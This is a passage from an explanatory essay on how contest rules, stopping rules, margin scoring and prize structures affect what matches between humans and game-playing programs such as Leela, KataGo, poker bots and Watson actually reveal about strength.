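Entrants found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela would usually allow a repetition while still far behind. According to Leela Chess Zero, they also remarked that draws generally would not help them win the prize. Thirty draws would make the score 15–15, which is not a plus score, and each draw uses up one of the 30 games.

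Once a player is ahead, though, a draw protects the lead. One win and 29 draws make 15½–14½, which is enough. The best plan for a contestant who wants to pass would therefore be to play for wins until she is one point ahead, then draw every remaining game by repeating moves, as the weaker player did after winning the first game of the two-game match.

A player who wins 40 per cent of her games when she plays for a win, and loses the rest, has about a 10 per cent chance of a plus score if she plays all 30 games this way. If she could also draw at will, she could draw every remaining game once she was ahead, and her chance would rise to about 65 per cent. For a player who wins 60 per cent, the chance would be 82 per cent without draws and 97 per cent with them. Draws at will therefore reduce the likelihood ratio of a plus score, comparing the stronger player with the weaker, from 8.5 to 1.5.

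No one can draw every blitz game at will, so 65 per cent is an upper limit. Xiong's six-point lead also suggests that he kept playing for wins, because a player following this plan would have stopped trying to win once he led by one. The loophole mattered little because almost nobody got far enough to use it.

#### Two knights

In the next challenge, which opened on 21 March, Leela started without its two knights. The prize was again $300, but it would go to the first player to have at least ten wins and more wins than losses overall. There was no fixed number of games. Each side had three minutes per game with no extra time per move, and Kaufman planned to add one second per move only after several top blitz players had failed.

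Kaufman considered two knights a slightly larger head start than queen for knight. But the two-knight version of Leela had a network trained for such odds, while the queen-for-knight version had used one trained for rook odds, and the two-knight version's results against people were almost as good. Drozdowski had just beaten it convincingly in test games with the extra second. Kaufman expected that the winner would again have to be at the level of the world's best grandmasters, at least in blitz. He published his announcement before the challenge opened, so it doesn't include a result.

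Two knights are a far larger head start at slow time limits. In the Jerusalem tournament, Leela Chess Zero won one game, lost one and drew three at these odds, an even score against club-level and master opponents. Five games are too few to locate the break-even point precisely.

The ten-win condition closes the loophole in the queen-for-knight rules. A player who wins her first game still needs nine more wins, so she can't win the match by drawing every game after that. Draws only make the match longer, because there is always another game.

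### How repeated attempts change a pass

A player who failed the queen-for-knight challenge could start a new run of 30 games without carrying over earlier results, but in the two-knight challenge every loss since the opening day counted. The table gives the chance of passing for players who never draw.

| Share of games won | One run of 30 games | At least one of five runs | Open-ended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
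| 30% | 0.6% | 3% | 5% |
| 40% | 10% | 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 43% | 94% | 100% |
| 60% | 82% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The player who wins 40 per cent of her games fails a single run about 90 per cent of the time. She fails five runs in a row with probability 0.903⁵, or 60 per cent, so she wins the prize the other 40 per cent of the time.

Under the open-ended rule she has two ways to succeed. She passes immediately on her tenth win if she has lost nine games or fewer by then, which happens 18.6 per cent of the time. Otherwise she is level or behind and has to catch up. If *p* is her chance of winning a game, *q* is her chance of losing it and she is *k* points behind, her chance of ever getting one point ahead is

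(p/q)^(k+1)

when *p* is smaller than *q*. From a level score that is 0.4/0.6, or 67 per cent, and from five behind it is about 9 per cent. Catching up adds 12.4 percentage points, for a total of 31 per cent. A rule with no limit on the number of games can therefore be stricter than five short attempts, because a bad start keeps counting against her.

Under the open-ended rule, an equal or stronger player will eventually be ahead if she keeps playing. Someone who wins exactly half her games may need a very long time, though, so in practice the result also depends on how long people are willing to continue.

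#### Many entrants

Attempts by different people have the same effect as repeated attempts by one person. Thirteen named entrants played queen for knight at the slower limit. If each had won 40 per cent of their games and made one attempt, the chance that at least one would claim the prize would have been 73 per cent, although none was the program's equal. Under the open-ended rule, that chance would have been over 99 per cent.

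The headline "Grandmaster beats Leela" would be equally true in that case. The information Kaufman published with Xiong's win makes it more convincing. Xiong was one of the strongest blitz players to enter, and most of the others were far from an even score, so he was not just the lucky one in a group of near-equals.

#### When the stopping rule doesn't matter

An observer with the complete record can largely ignore the stopping rule when comparing two possible win rates. Each win is 1.5 times as likely for a player who wins 60 per cent of her games as for one who wins 40 per cent, and each loss is 1.5 times as likely for the weaker player. If Xiong had no draws, his lead of six gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to the sixth power, or about 11, in favour of the 60 per cent rate. The ratio is the same whether he planned to play 34 games or stopped when he got the prize.

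Under the two-knight rule, the records of players who pass can differ greatly in how strongly they support the higher win rate. Passing with 10–3 gives a likelihood ratio of about 17 in favour of the higher rate, while passing with 40–39 gives only 1.5. An observer who knows only that a player passed should use a ratio of 3.2, because a player with the higher rate always passes and one with the lower rate passes 31 per cent of the time.

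This method works only if the record includes every game. Players who report their best 30 games and omit the earlier ones leave out mostly losses, and no calculation on the remaining games can recover them. The method also assumes that a player's strength is constant, but Xiong found his earlier practice against a version of Leela without its queen quite helpful.

A stopping rule can also make a score look worse. One top grandmaster intended to play three blitz games against Leela at knight odds. He won the first and lost the next two, then decided to continue until he won again. He never did, and finished with 12.5 per cent. If he had stopped after three games as planned, he would have scored 33 per cent. Even 12.5 per cent was much better than the 4 per cent that players from the world's top 50 had scored in 80 earlier games.

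### Rules that allow for repeated attempts

The simplest remedy is to give each player one attempt, which she must declare before the first game. The player who wins 40 per cent of her games then passes 10 per cent of the time, as in the table. The disadvantage is that a good player who wins 60 per cent of her games still fails 18 per cent of the time.

Organisers can instead allow several attempts and raise the pass mark to offset the extra chances. If they require 18 points out of 30 and allow five runs, the 40 per cent player has a 2.1 per cent chance in each run and about 10 per cent overall, the same as with one run at the lower mark. The 60 per cent player has about a 99 per cent chance of passing at least once.

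A third possibility is a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The organiser chooses two levels of strength to tell apart and the error rates she will accept, and the contest continues until the evidence for one level is strong enough. Stockfish's developers use such tests to decide whether a change has made the chess engine stronger.

A test to tell a player who wins 60 per cent of games from one who wins 40 per cent, with an error rate of at most 5 per cent either way, should stop when the likelihood ratio reaches 19 or falls to 1/19. Each win multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each loss divides it by 1.5. A lead of seven wins gives a ratio of 17 and a lead of eight gives 26, so the player passes when she is eight wins ahead and fails when she is eight behind. Under this rule, the weaker player passes 3.8 per cent of the time and the stronger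 one 96.2 per cent.

The test takes an average of 37 games for either of these players. A fixed-length match would need about 77 games to be equally reliable, because it continues after the answer is clear. If the player wins exactly half her games, the test takes 64 games on average and she passes half the time.

Unlike the two-knight rule, the sequential test has a point at which the player fails. Without one, a contestant can continue through any losing streak and stop at the first favourable moment. The player must also be limited to one attempt, because with five, the weaker player's chance of passing at least once rises from 3.8 to 17 per cent.

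Draws leave the likelihood ratio almost unchanged if both players draw equally often, so they lengthen this test without helping anyone pass. A contestant trying to pass gains nothing by repeating moves to force a draw when she is ahead. She could use draws to avoid losing from bad positions, but that takes some skill, which the test would then partly measure.

Publishing every attempt is useful whatever the pass criterion. It takes the organiser little effort when the games are online, and it lets others calculate the pass rate among all entrants as well as the winner's score. For Kaufman's stated aims, which included measuring Leela's rating and comparing handicaps, the 400 or so games by players who mostly failed were more useful than the 30 that earned the prize.

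### Challenges that reward finding one weakness

Xiong had to outscore Leela over a whole series. Other challenges reward anyone who beats a program even once, which encourages entrants to search for a single flaw.

In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play its program OpenAI Five for several days at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. The program had just beaten the world champion team, OG, by two games to none. In the public event, the OpenAI Five Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of them, losing 42 to 29 different teams.

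The program's score of 99.4 per cent shows that it was far stronger, on average, than the people it met. If every team had had the same small chance of winning, nearly all of the 42 human wins would have gone to different teams. But some teams won more than once, either because they were much better than the rest or because they had found tactics that worked repeatedly. The same score could come from a program that loses a few games by chance or from one that loses almost every game to a particular plan few people have discovered.

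Average strength is a program's expected score against the opponents it usually meets. Worst-case strength is its lowest expected score against any possible opponent. Suppose a program wins every game against 999 of a thousand possible strategies and loses every game against the last one. If opponents choose among the strategies at random, the program averages 99.9 per cent, but its worst-case score is zero. If somebody then publishes the last strategy and half the program's opponents adopt it, the average falls to about 50 per cent, even though the program has not changed.

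#### Adversarial play against Go programs

The clearest example comes from Go. In 2022, a research team including Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which Shin Jin-seo later played. The attacking program learned by playing a very large number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at settings that made KataGo stronger than any human player.

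The main attack was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. The attack was simple enough for a person to learn. Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it in early 2023 to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

The attacking program was otherwise a poor Go player, and ordinary amateurs could beat it. Under the Elo formula, a 97 per cent score puts the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, which was far above the best professionals, so amateurs should have had no chance against the attacker. Elo ratings place all players on one line, so they can't represent a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the attacker.

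In 2024 several of the same researchers tested three defences: the developers' extra training on ring positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a network with a different design. The defences stopped some of the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each defended program. Many of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, so training against some versions of it had not protected the programs against others.

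These attackers could play millions of games against a copy that never changed, which an ordinary contestant can't do. Lee had only three games to study AlphaGo before he beat it. Shin did not try the ring attack in 2026, so his match doesn't show whether KataGo's current version can resist it. A person's result in a short match depends on which weaknesses they know about or can find in time, and it will usually fall between the program's average and worst-case performance.

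An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence that a program has no such flaw, unless many capable people have looked for one. If a flaw exists and each serious entrant has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, there is a 37 per cent chance that a hundred entrants will all miss it.

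## Scoring by margin in Go, poker and quiz games

Some games produce a margin as well as a winner, such as points in Go or chips in poker. When one side almost always wins, the margin can be far more informative than a count of wins, which doesn't distinguish narrow wins from large ones.

Suppose a player loses to one program by an average of 20 points and to a stronger one by an average of 30, each with a standard deviation of 10. She loses 97.7 per cent of her games to the weaker program and 99.9 per cent to the stronger. If she plays one of them without knowing which and loses ten games in a row, the likelihood ratio in favour of the stronger program is only 1.24. If her average losing margin in those games is 30 points, the ratio is about 148. Knowing the margins helps less when the two sides are nearly equal, but an observer who knows only who won still needs about 1.6 times as many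 games as one who knows the margins.

These figures assume that both sides try to win by as much as possible, but a contestant who earns nothing extra for a large win has no reason to try for one.

### Go programs and the score

AlphaGo's training counted every win as +1 and every loss as −1, so a win by half a point was worth as much as a win by fifty. The program therefore gave up points whenever doing so made a win more likely.

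In an invented example, a program that is ahead can choose a quiet line, which finishes 2 points ahead on average with a spread of 1, or a fighting line, which finishes 12 points ahead on average with a spread of 8. By the pass-mark formula, the quiet line wins 97.7 per cent of the time and the fighting line 93.3 per cent. A program with AlphaGo's objective therefore plays the quiet line and usually wins by about 2 points.

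In May 2017, AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie by half a point, the smallest possible margin. A few months earlier, a version of the same program had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. That streak would be almost impossible for a program only half a point stronger than its opponents, so the narrow win was not evidence that Ke had come close to AlphaGo's level.

KataGo's objective also includes the score. The paper that introduced it, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), gives the value of a final margin *x* as

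value = sign(x) + c × f((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, *x*₀ is the program's current estimate of the margin, *b* is the width of the board and *f* is an S-shaped curve that flattens out for large gains and losses. The constant *c* sets how much the score matters, and was 0.4 for most of the main training run. At that setting, ten extra points are worth about as much as 6 percentage points of winning chance. KataGo would therefore choose the fighting line in the example, which lowers its winning chance by only 4.4 percentage points and gains ten points on average.

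According to the paper, this makes KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. It also makes KataGo's margins more informative than AlphaGo's, but only when the opponent also cares about the score. Shin Jin-seo had no financial reason to care about it, so his winning margins are a rough guide at best.

### Chips per hand in poker

Poker is normally scored by margin. Most of the research matches use two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Before each hand, one player must make a small bet and the other must bet twice as much, an amount called the "big blind". Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and the players bet at each stage. In these matches, both players start every hand with the same number of chips, usually 200 big blinds, so no hand affects the next.

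The usual measure in poker is the average number of big blinds won per hundred hands. Strong professionals win about 5, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). A player who folds every hand loses 75.

If organisers pay a player a fixed amount per chip, she has no reason to change her style when she is ahead or behind. More variable results don't raise her average pay, so weaker contestants have no incentive to take the extra risks that would improve their chances of reaching a pass mark.

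But luck makes a poker margin very imprecise. If the standard deviation of a single hand is 20 big blinds, which is within the range that the matches below imply, an advantage of 5 big blinds per hundred hands reaches twice its standard error only after 640,000 hands. Four professionals playing a combined 6,000 hands a day would need more than three months to play that many.

### Playing the same cards twice

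Organisers can cancel some of this luck with duplicate deals, in which two people play the same cards against the program with the seats reversed. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives an example. One person holds a pair of aces against the program's pair of kings and wins $5,000. In another room, her partner holds the kings against the program's aces and loses $10,000. The program won $5,000 over the two hands, although the first hand alone makes the humans look better.

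In 2007, the program Polaris played two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, at limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet. Over four sessions Eslami lost $2,275 and Laak won $2,670, so together they finished $395 ahead. An observer who saw only one of them play would have greatly misjudged the match.

According to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, a side won a session of the match if it finished at least 25 small bets ($250) ahead, and any smaller lead counted as a draw. The professionals earned money for each session they won.

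| Session | Eslami | Laak | Combined | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$395 | −$465 | −$70 | Draw |
| 2 | −$2,495 | +$1,570 | −$925 | Polaris wins |
| 3 | −$635 | +$1,455 | +$820 | Humans win |
| 4 | +$460 | +$110 | +$570 | Humans win |

The humans won two sessions to one, but the University of Alberta found no statistically significant difference in skill over the whole match. Scoring by session also restored the usual incentives to gamble when just short of the margin needed to win a session and to play safe when just past it.

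Duplicate deals are still used in Softmax's poker league for language models, which plays every shuffled deck twice with the seats rotated and scores the net chips. The method cancels only the luck of the deal. If one player bluffs and the partner with the same cards doesn't, the two hands play out differently, and chance affects how each one ends.

### AIVAT and estimated luck

A more powerful method estimates how lucky each hand was and subtracts that luck from the result. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that most later matches used.

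Suppose a human and a program have each bet 20 big blinds with one card to come, and the program has an 80 per cent chance of winning. On average the program will win 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12 big blinds. AIVAT adds a correction equal to the expected value before the card minus the value after it:

- **The program wins.** The correction is 12 − 20 = −8, so the adjusted result is 20 − 8 = 12.
- **The program loses.** The correction is 12 − (−20) = 32, so the adjusted result is −20 + 32 = 12.

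Both outcomes now count as 12, which is what the program's play up to that point was worth.

In practice the values are estimates, but errors in them do not bias the average. If the estimates were +10 for a win and −10 for a loss, the expected value before the card would be 6. The adjusted results would be 16 after a win and −4 after a loss, and their average, 0.8 × 16 − 0.2 × 4, is still 12. Poor estimates leave more luck in the result. Burch and colleagues proved that the average is unbiased in general, so a player can't raise her expected score by adapting her play to the method.

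AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, because its operators know how likely each choice was. It also averages over the other private cards the program could have held while playing the hand the same way. It can't do this for a human, because nobody knows how likely the human was to make each choice. It can still reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten.

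### Four matches against professionals

The table gives every margin in big blinds per hundred hands, from the program's side. The figures for DeepStack and Pluribus include the AIVAT adjustment.

| Program | Hands | Margin | Statistical strength | How organisers paid the humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | −9.2 | Significant at 90%, not at 95% | $10,000 each, plus a share of $60,000 |
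| DeepStack, played in 2016 | 44,852 | +48.6 | Over 20 standard errors | Prizes for the top three only |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | +14.7 | P = 0.0002 | $20,000 each, plus a share of $120,000 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 10,000 | +4.8 | 1.9 standard errors | $0.40 to $1.60 a hand, by performance |

#### Claudico and Libratus

Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost 732,713 chips to four of the best two-player poker specialists. Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* called the result a statistical draw, while Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, called it a relatively decisive win for the humans. If the significance test was two-sided, the result is four to seven times as likely if the humans' true advantage equalled the observed margin than if the two sides were equal. Calling the result a draw leaves out this moderate evidence that Claudico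 was weaker.

The pay formula rewarded each player for beating the other humans. Each of the four got $10,000, and the top three shared another $60,000 in proportion to how far they finished above the player with the lowest profit. If they had finished with profits of 500,000, 300,000, 100,000 and −100,000 chips, they would have earned $40,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000. They would have earned the same amounts if each had finished a million chips lower.

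This formula follows the margin fairly closely, because players could only get ahead of each other by winning more chips from the program. But it distorts the incentive to take risks at both ends of the ranking. In the example, suppose a player can gamble 300,000 chips at even odds late in the match. The gamble costs the leader an average of $2,000, because each further chip earns a smaller share of the pool. The player in last place gains an average of about $4,300, because she can't fall below $10,000.

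Libratus, Claudico's successor, played for a larger pool that the organisers divided on the same principle. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it beat each of its four opponents. It won about $1.78 million in chips in total, which the professionals did not have to pay. By the same calculation as for Claudico, this result is at least 500 times as likely if the true margin equalled the observed one as it is if the sides were equal. Gambling by whichever player was last could hardly explain this result.

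The margins are averages over programs that changed during play. Claudico's team removed some of the program's largest bets partway through the match, although one of the professionals later said those bets had been profitable. Overnight, Libratus computed responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

#### DeepStack and prizes for the top three

DeepStack, built mainly at the University of Alberta, won by a margin more than three times as large as Libratus's. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (*DeepStack*, 2017) recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries and asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks. The players knew when they registered that only the best three who finished would win prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

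Such prizes encourage risk, because fourth place pays no more than last. Suppose a player loses 40 big blinds per hundred hands on average, and third place requires a loss of 20 or less. Over 3,000 hands, luck gives her raw chip results a standard deviation of about 45 big blinds per hundred, so she would reach third place 33 per cent of the time. DeepStack's organisers ranked players by their AIVAT scores, which reduced the standard deviation by 85 per cent. That would lower it to about 7 here, and her chance of third place to 0.2 per cent.

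If she plays wildly enough to double the spread of her AIVAT score, her chance rises to about 8 per cent. The wild style would still benefit her even if she lost up to 20 more big blinds per hundred hands by playing that way. The adjustment makes it much harder to win a prize by luck, but a player who is behind still has a reason to gamble. If she loses more chips by gambling, the program looks stronger.

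The prizes also gave players who fell behind little reason to continue. Only 11 of the 33 finished, and they lost 39.4 big blinds per hundred hands. The other 22 lost about 74 (calculated from the published totals), almost exactly what they would have lost by folding every hand. If they were competent professionals, they can't all have been trying their best, though some may have been weaker players.

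The result is still strong evidence that DeepStack was better than most of these players. Its advantage was statistically significant against 10 of the 11 who finished, and it led the best of them by an estimated 7 big blinds per hundred hands. The result is not evidence that DeepStack was stronger than Libratus. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialize in two-player poker, whereas Libratus's did.

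#### Pluribus and the choice of adjustment

Pluribus played six-player poker, with five professionals at the table in its main experiment. Its margin of 4.8 had a standard error of 2.5, so the result is about six times as likely if the true margin was 4.8 as if it was zero. That is roughly as strong as the evidence against Claudico, but unlike that result, this one counted as significant because the Pluribus team used a one-sided test, which gave a P value of 0.028. A two-sided test would have given about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

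In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by 3.2 big blinds per hundred hands with a standard error of 1.5. Each human received $2,000 for taking part, and the one who did better received another $2,000. Neither knew how the other was doing, so they couldn't adjust their risks to the gap between their scores.

Pluribus finished the main experiment with fewer chips than it started with, so the conclusion that it was winning depends entirely on the adjustment for luck. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) uses the experiment's 10,000 hands to show how someone could misuse such an adjustment.

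Kim and Sandholm chose the estimated values after seeing the results. They picked values that made the scores as consistent as possible, and every player then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per hundred hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings must be another's losses. With other values, they could "prove" that any given player had won or that he had lost. The guarantee against bias covers only values that researchers fix before they see the hands. Kim and Sandholm say that the original Pluribus results were correct, but their experiment shows that an adjusted margin is trustworthy only if nobody could choose the adjustment to get a preferred result.

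### Poker tests in 2026

The main poker tests published in 2026 set programs against other programs. Provost and colleagues explain that top professionals expect to earn as much from a research match as they would at high-stakes tables, and that a match has to last weeks.

Their benchmark instead has language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program, and uses AIVAT to adjust the scores. GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 136 big blinds per hundred hands, about twice as much as an agent that always folded. The best model in the March 2026 results, GPT-5.3, lost 16. In *PokerSkill* (May 2026), Li, Wang and Huang gave GPT-5.5 detailed advice written by expert players for each type of situation, and its losses fell from 13.2 to 5.7. Google also announced a two-player poker tournament for language models in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026).

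A win-loss record would have hidden most of this progress, because every model lost. But the margin shows only how a model does against GTO Wizard AI, which plays close to an equilibrium strategy, one that no opponent can beat on average. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponent's habits, so the margin may miss weaknesses that another opponent would exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round once an opponent notices the pattern.

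This difference can be large in poker. The older program Slumbot lost to GTO Wizard AI by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands. Moravčík and colleagues report that a method designed to exploit weaknesses, with full access to the program's probabilities, beat a 2016 version of Slumbot by 402 big blinds per hundred hands. Provost and colleagues think current language models are probably easy to exploit too, because they are predictable. A professional with time to study one might therefore beat it by much more than GTO Wizard AI does.

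### Watson's wagers

On the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, contestants gain money for right answers and lose it for wrong ones, and on some questions they choose how much to risk. In February 2011, IBM's program Watson played a two-game match against the former champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. The prizes were $1 million for first place, $300,000 for second and $200,000 for third, regardless of the contestants' totals.

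*Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes how IBM's team simulated the game to find the wagers that gave Watson the best chance of winning. The last wager of the match illustrates this strategy. Over the two games, Watson had $59,174 and Jennings had $23,000. Watson could bet up to $23,440, its total from the second game, and Jennings could reach at most $41,200.

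Watson bet $17,973, the most it could bet and still be certain of winning. A wrong answer would have left it with $41,201, one dollar more than Jennings could reach. A contestant maximizing its expected total would have bet all $23,440 if it was more likely to be right than wrong, and nothing otherwise.

Jennings was no longer playing to win either. Rutter could reach $21,600, so Jennings bet only $1,000, which secured second place even if he answered incorrectly. All three answered correctly, and the match ended with $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

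Watson's total was 3.2 times Jennings's. If all three players had bet everything they could on the final question, it would have been only twice as large, even though each player's knowledge would have been the same. The earlier totals also depended on who pressed the buzzer first, and Watson was very fast and consistent at that.

### Doubling in backgammon

During a backgammon game, a player may offer to double the stakes before rolling the dice. The opponent must either concede the game at the current stake or accept and play on at twice the stake. Only the player who accepted may offer the next double.

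When people play for money, each point is worth the same, but in a match to a fixed number of points, the value of a point depends on the score. In *Match Play*, Robertie gives an example in which Black leads 12–4 in a match to 15. The stake is 2 points, and Black has the right to double and an 86 per cent chance of winning the game.

For money, he should double. Playing on at the current stake would earn him an average of 0.86 × 2 − 0.14 × 2 = 1.44 points. If he doubles, White should concede 2 points, because White would lose more than that on average by playing on.

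In the match, Black's chances are different:

| Black's choice | White's reply | Black wins the match |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the stake at 2 | – | 95.6% |
| Double to 4 | Concede | 97% |
| Double to 4 | Accept, then double to 8 | 93% |

If Black keeps the stake at 2, he leads 14–4 after a win and 12–6 after a loss. Robertie puts his chances of winning the match from those scores at 97 and 87 per cent, so his overall chance is 0.86 × 0.97 + 0.14 × 0.87 = 0.956. If Black doubles to 4, White should accept and redouble to 8, because losing at 4 would already cost him the match. Black then wins the match immediately 86 per cent of the time. Otherwise the score is 12–12, and Black has an even chance of winning the match.

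White's best reply leaves Black with a 93 per cent chance of winning, so Black should not double. He needs only three more points, and a larger stake would put his whole lead at risk for points he mostly can't use. An observer who judged him by average points would count the correct decision as a mistake.

Dice can also produce a large margin for the weaker player. In 1979, Hans Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beat the world backgammon champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1. Berliner's analysis found that Villa had played better and the program had been lucky. The margin over a few games, uncorrected for luck, was a poor measure of ability.

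### How organisers could pay for margins

A margin is most informative when each player's pay depends directly on her own result against the machine. Libratus's organisers could have given each professional $70,000 at the start and deducted $5 for every big blind lost. The professionals lost about 4,400 big blinds each on average, so their pay would have averaged about $48,000, and the total would have stayed within the $200,000 pool.

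A player in last place would then have had no special reason to gamble, since every further loss would have cost her money. Her pay would have reached zero only after she lost 14,000 big blinds, more than three times the average. Organisers could also reduce the effect of luck on her pay by basing it on AIVAT scores instead of chips, with the estimated values fixed before the match.

The drawback is that the organisers would not know the cost in advance. If the four professionals had broken even, the bill would have been $280,000. Dividing a fixed pool according to relative performance avoids this problem but makes each player's pay depend on how the other humans do.

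## Knock-outs, leagues and leaderboards

When a contest ranks many entrants and rewards the highest places, the pass mark is the score of the lowest-placed prize-winner, so nobody knows it in advance. If one entrant in ten wins a prize, that score is usually far above average, and under the pass-mark formula a wide spread of results improves an entrant's chances. If nine in ten win, an entrant only has to avoid the bottom tenth, so a cautious strategy works better.

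Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004) found in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* that entrants do better with more variable results when fewer than half of them win, and with steadier results when more than half win. They also found that when there are few prizes, entrants benefit if their results are less correlated with those of the others.

Suppose ten programmers enter a contest with hidden test data. There is a 60 per cent chance that the data will suit method A and a 40 per cent chance that they will suit method B. Everyone who picked the right method finishes ahead of everyone who didn't, and the order within each group is random. If all ten use A, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. A programmer who switches to B has a 40 per cent chance of coming first, although B is the worse method. If there are nine prizes, she should stay with A, because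 switching would raise her chance of coming last from 10 to 60 per cent.

### Ten equal entrants

Gaba and colleagues' threshold depends on results being symmetrical around the average. Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Winning ways*, let contestants choose any pattern of scores from zero upwards, as long as the average stays the same. If *n* equal contestants average *μ* points and compete for *m* equal prizes, the highest score any of them should aim for is

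*μ* × *n*/*m*

The table shows the equilibrium of their model for ten entrants who each average 50 points.

| Prizes | Range of scores | Median score | Standard deviation | Chance of scoring below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–500 | 1 | 103 | 77% |
| 5 | 0–100 | 50 | 41 | 50% |
| 9 | 0–56 | 55 | 11 | 23% |

With one prize, entrants usually score almost nothing and occasionally score hundreds. Their chance of winning is proportional to their score, so 50 points win 10 per cent of the time and 250 points win half the time. If some score gave a better chance per point, everyone would aim for it until the advantage disappeared. Risk-taking grows steadily as prizes become scarcer. When the share of entrants who win prizes falls below half, only the pattern changes, from rare very low scores to rare very high ones.

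In each of the three contests, an entrant who always scored exactly 50 would be as likely as her rivals to win a prize. But her average place would be third in the contest with one prize and eighth in the contest with nine. Her ability is the same in both, so anyone who judged her by her average place would be measuring the effect of the prize structure.

### What a first place is worth

In another invented field, one strong entrant averages 55 points and nine weaker ones average 45. They can play steadily, with a spread of 5, or gamble, with a spread of 20. Results follow a bell curve, and only first place earns a prize.

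| Style | Strong entrant comes first | Each weaker entrant comes first | Strong entrant's average place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All play steadily | 67% | 3.6% | 1.7 |
| All gamble | 20% | 8.9% | 4.3 |
| Only the weaker nine gamble | 5% | 10.5% | 3.8 |

If everyone plays steadily, the strong entrant is about 19 times as likely to finish first as any particular weaker one. If everyone gambles, it is 2.2 times as likely. In the last row it is only half as likely, so winning is evidence of being one of the weaker players. A program that plays the same way whatever the prizes is in the strong entrant's position in that row. It would rarely win, and its usual place, around fourth of ten, would not show that it was the best in the field.

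Fang and Noe (2021), in *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?*, argue that organisers can reduce this problem by rewarding more people. When many contestants compete for a few promotions, they take large risks, which weakens the link between performance and ability. Promoting some people who are unlikely to deserve it can therefore improve selection overall.

The right prizes also depend on what the organisers want to find out. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) shows that a single prize produces the best top result. But in the paper's simplest case, with ten players, paying the first seven equally produces the best fifth-placed result. A single prize is better suited to finding out how good the best entry can be than how good the contestants generally are.

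Prizes affect effort too. *Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) found that more unequal prizes or more entrants always made equal contestants try less hard when each further unit of effort is harder than the last. But *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023) found that a single prize produces the most effort when contestants choose their risk as well as their effort. A low score in a winner-take-all contest may therefore come from low effort, a failed gamble or low ability.

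### Experiments on rank and risk

Fang, Ke and their colleagues tested their model in a laboratory, where participants built their own distribution of scores on a screen. As predicted, participants took more risk when the organisers added contestants without adding prizes. Contrary to another prediction, enlarging a contest while keeping the share of winners the same did not make scores more spread out.

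Other experiments fit the theory less well. In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024), 400 students guessed whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. Before each guess a student could turn over between 5 and 15 cards, up to a total of 100 per round. Turning over five cards each time allowed 20 guesses, each about 71 per cent likely to be right, while turning over all 15 allowed only six or seven safe ones. Students gained a point for each correct guess and lost one for each wrong guess.

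Some students earned $1.50 a point. Others competed in groups of five, where the leader earned $2.50 a point, the last student $0.50 and the rest $1.50. When students knew nothing about their rivals, competition made them slightly more careful, reducing their guesses by about one, though this effect was only marginally significant. When they could see their rivals' scores or methods, competition led them to make about one more guess.

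Brookins and colleagues also review earlier work in which people near the bottom did not take more risk than those above them. In one experiment, participants who saw their peers' wages then took more risk, whether they earned more or less than those peers. A study of mutual funds found that leading managers took more risk after an interim review and trailing managers took less.

Weak contestants can also have good reason to play safe. Noe and Fang (2015), in *Skewing the odds*, analyse contests in which each contestant's ability is known only to that contestant. If the gap between weak and strong contestants is large enough, the weak choose steady results that never beat those of the strong, and the ranking separates the two groups perfectly. Gambling distorts a ranking mainly when contestants are close enough to the prizes for the risk to be worthwhile.

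### Four tournament formats

The format determines who plays whom and how many games decide the ranking. Suppose the best of eight players wins 60 per cent of her games against each of the others, who are all equal, and no game is drawn. In a knock-out with four-game matches and a deciding game after 2–2, she wins each match 68 per cent of the time. She has to win three matches in a row, so she wins the tournament only 32 per cent of the time.

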